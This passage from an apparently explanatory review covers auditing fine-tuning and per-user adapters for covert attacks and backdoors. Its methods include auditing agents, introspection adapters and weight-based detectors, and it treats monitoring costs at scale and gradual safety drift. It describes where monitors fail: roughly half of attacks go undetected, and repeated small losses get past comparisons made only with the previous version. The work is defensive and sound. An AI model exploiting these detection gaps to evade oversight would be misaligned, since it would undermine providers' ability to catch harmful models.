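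Some of the false alarms were partly right. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Training on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. The agent was wrong to flag these cases as attacks, but a provider would still want to know that refusals had weakened. It could ask the customer to repair the dataset, and close accounts only when there is evidence of intent. The alarms about the protein model were less useful, because the agent often gave it a high score after judging that the dataset taught false medical information.

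The researchers also ran ten audits of each job and gave the reports to an eleventh agent, which investigated further and made the final decision. Using only the dataset and questions to both models, this version detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Individual audits of the same model often disagreed, and the final agent could check the disputed claims.

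A basic audit took several minutes and cost about $1, a small addition for most businesses, since the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average. But it would nearly double the provider's price for the ten-example job on GPT-4.1, which costs $1.25, and the ten-audit version would cost several times as much as the training.

The researchers acknowledge that attackers would still often succeed against an audit that detects about half of attacks. An imperfect audit is still worth having, because in the earlier cost example, blocking a larger share of attempts greatly increased the attacker's expenses. The choice of model also mattered, and Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind today's models. With the dataset and questions alone, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet. A current model might do much better with the same tools, but attackers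 have better models too.

### Asking a model what it has learned

An auditor without the dataset can try to make the fine-tuned model describe its own training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 versions of Llama-3.3-70B with known habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single LoRA that, when added to any of these versions, made it describe its habit. They hoped the same LoRA would work on versions it had not been trained on.

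The test used nine models that someone had covertly fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. The system produced five guesses about each model, and at least one guess was correct 57.8% of the time. It identified seven of the nine models at least once in five attempts.

This is close to the auditing agent's 56.2%, but the two numbers measure different things. Shenoy and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and they warn that the adapter often makes up habits for models that don't have them. A provider that acted on every report would accuse many innocent customers. The method also seems unreliable outside the conditions it was trained for. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested introspection adapters on eight fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%.

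Building an introspection adapter takes a lot of resources, but a provider needs only one for each base model and can then apply it to many versions with little extra effort. The method would therefore suit personalization with per-user adapters that all sit on one shared model, if researchers can reduce the invented reports.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that requires only query access to the original and fine-tuned models, including the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. An independent auditor could run it without the weights or the customer's data, but would need a list of possible tasks that includes the one the attacker targeted.

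### Reading harm from an adapter's weights

A provider that holds the weights can examine the change itself. For each weight matrix, the change is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The sum on the right splits the change into parts, each with a strength $\sigma_i$ and a direction $u_i$ in which it pushes the model's internal state. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the strongest directions tend to match behaviours the model has newly learned. Its method records the range of activity along each direction during ordinary use and flags activity outside that range.

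On models with a hidden behaviour that overrode their refusals, the method flagged 93 to 100% of the requests that triggered the behaviour, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. It detected between 36% and 95% of questions about subjects that developers had trained models to forget. A narrow, unusual behaviour is evidently easier to find this way than a broad change. A user's adapter that slightly weakened refusals everywhere might not produce any activity that stood out.

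Other detectors classify an adapter without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced adapters for three families of small models to 20 numbers each and correctly classified every unseen test adapter as clean or poisoned.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) asked whether the weights also indicate how harmful an adapter is. He made or reused 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten were healthy, trained by SFT on answers people had preferred. Fourteen came from DPO with reversed preferences, eight about harmlessness and six about helpfulness. Most of the rest came from a method that writes a change directly into the weights without training. For each adapter, Paul measured the size, shape and direction of the change in every layer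 and gave these measurements to a simple classifier.

The classifier perfectly separated healthy adapters from altered ones among the 11 it had not seen before. The adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's suspicion score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the harmful-compliance rate, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

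That correlation is weak evidence that the classifier measures degrees of harm. Nearly all healthy adapters scored close to 0 and nearly all DPO adapters close to 1, so it mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. Every healthy adapter was trained with SFT and every altered one in this comparison with DPO, so the classifier could have learned to recognise DPO. The adapters with reversed helpfulness preferences give some reason to suspect this, because they scored as high as the harmful ones but complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests.

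The two kinds of DPO adapter differ only in their data, so telling them apart is a better test of the classifier. It did this without error, but on a test set of only five. Among the adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences, ranking by the size of the change almost exactly matched ranking by harmful compliance. If larger studies confirm these results, a provider could first identify the kind of change and then estimate its severity from its size.

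The classifier failed completely on the adapters made without training, rating all of them healthier than every DPO adapter. Models with these adapters couldn't write coherent text, so the failure may not matter much in practice. A hosted provider also runs the training itself and can build a separate detector for each method it offers. The greater problem is that real users' adapters would differ in subject, language and style, and a detector would have to ignore those differences. Paul's healthy adapters were all trained on the same collection of answers. Designs that put less personal data in the weights also leave less to inspect. At the extreme, Sui and colleagues fit only eight numbers per user in LINEUP.

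### Ten million updates

All of these methods would have to work on a much larger scale for personalization than for fine-tuning. Suppose a provider retrains ten million per-user adapters and tests each one with 300 harmful prompts. If an adapter has a true failure rate of $p$, the chance that it passes all 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. With $p$ at 1%, this is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$$

If a provider tests an adapter on 300 prompts and sees no failures, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Even at a 1% rate, the failures could all be on one subject, which would make the adapter very unsafe for someone interested in that subject.

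Testing all ten million adapters with 300 prompts each means generating and judging three billion answers. At 200 tokens per answer and the $12 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for output from a tuned GPT-4.1, generating the answers would cost $7.2 million, before the cost of judging them. A basic $1 audit of each adapter by an agent would cost $10 million. The provider would have to pay again after the next round of updates.

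The developer could instead run a detector that needs little compute on every update and investigate only the alerts. This is difficult because malicious updates are probably rare. Suppose 1 update in 10,000 is malicious, and the detector performs roughly as well as the auditing agent, catching half of the malicious updates with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Updates | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 500 |
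| Harmless | 9,999,000 | about 100,000 |

Only one alert in about 200 is real. Reviewing them by hand at ten minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, and the detector would still have missed 500 malicious updates. The same detector would be much more useful on a fine-tuning service with 1,000 jobs, 1% of them malicious. It would produce about 15 alerts, five of them real, and one employee could review them all in a few days. Both shares of malicious users are invented because no provider publishes its own.

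For half the alerts in the personalization example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000. By the same reasoning as for the 300 prompts, a developer would have to run the detector on about 60,000 harmless adapters without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. The auditing agent's false-alarm rate was measured on only five benign models, and Paul's study had only ten healthy adapters.

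Combining detectors helps if they make different mistakes. A second check with the same accuracy, applied only to the first one's alerts, would leave 250 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A third would leave 125 real alerts and about 10 false ones. But each stage misses half the remaining attackers, and two detectors that examine the same weights would probably make many of the same mistakes. It would make more sense to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an adapter's weights, its answers to test questions and the user's recent requests.

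The provider's response to an alert matters as much as the alert's accuracy. Closing 100,000 innocent accounts would be unacceptable. But the provider can tolerate many false alarms if it only switches off personalization for harmful-looking requests while a further test runs, since this would barely affect those users.

### Losses too small to notice each day

Repeated updates are another problem because each can look acceptable while the total loss of safety becomes severe. *SafeAnchor*, by Guo and colleagues, has the clearest figures. The combined safety score of an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat kept falling after the three rounds of harmless training described earlier.

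| After training on | Score | Change from previous version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 | | |
| Medicine | 78.3 | −13.1 | −13.1 |
| Law | 61.5 | −16.8 | −29.9 |
| Programming | 43.6 | −17.9 | −47.8 |
| Finance | 32.7 | −10.9 | −58.7 |
| Science | 24.9 | −7.8 | −66.5 |

If a provider sets an alarm for a 20-point fall in the score, the alarm sounds after the second round when each model is compared with the original, but never when each is compared with the previous version. The second method even makes the last two rounds look like an improvement, because the losses shrink as the score has less room to fall. The order of the subjects hardly mattered, and the final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible orders of the first three.

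Smaller, more frequent updates greatly increase the difference between the number of test prompts needed to compare a model with its previous version and the number needed to compare it with the original. Suppose an adapter's harmful-compliance rate starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every day. To distinguish today's model from yesterday's, the provider would need more than 300,000 test prompts for each version, given a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change. After 100 days, the rate has reached 12%, and about 100 prompts for each version would be enough to distinguish the model from the original. A provider that can run only a small test should therefore always compare with the original.

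SafeAnchor's monitor follows this rule. After each round, it puts 200 harmful test requests to the model and compares the refusal rate $s_t$ with the original rate $s_0$. It starts a repair if

$$s_t<(1-\tau)\,s_0$$

with $\tau$ set to 0.05. A model that originally refused 95% of the requests would need repair below about 90%. The repair is a short period of further training that mixes safety examples with the customer's data.

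Another part of SafeAnchor penalizes changes in the model's answers to safety questions, but measures them against the previous version. That penalty alone could permit a long series of small losses, so the fixed comparison is a useful addition. With the whole system, the score fell from 85.2 after three subjects to 81.6 after five, or about two points per round.

Most of that protection came from keeping training away from the directions in the weights that matter most for safety, which raised the score after three subjects from 43.6 to 82.4. The penalty added 1.3 points, and the monitor with its repairs added 1.5. The monitor started a repair only three times in 15 rounds, so it was mainly a backup. On a service without such prevention, it would start repairs much more often. A provider could also watch for drift during a job, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* does by tracking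 how far the weights have moved in total towards unsafe directions.

The experiments used two models with about 7 billion weights and at most five rounds, each with 5,000 examples on a professional subject. Nobody has published a similar measurement for hundreds of small updates from one person's chats. Losses might build up in the same way, or the effects of a user's varied conversations might partly cancel out.

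Fine-tuning services can avoid the problem fairly easily by using a test with fixed pass marks, such as OpenAI's, which doesn't become more lenient when the starting model is already damaged. For personalization, the provider has to keep the shared model available as a reference and repeat the comparison when it moves users to a new shared model. This is simpler with memory than with adapters, because the reference is the same model without the stored text.
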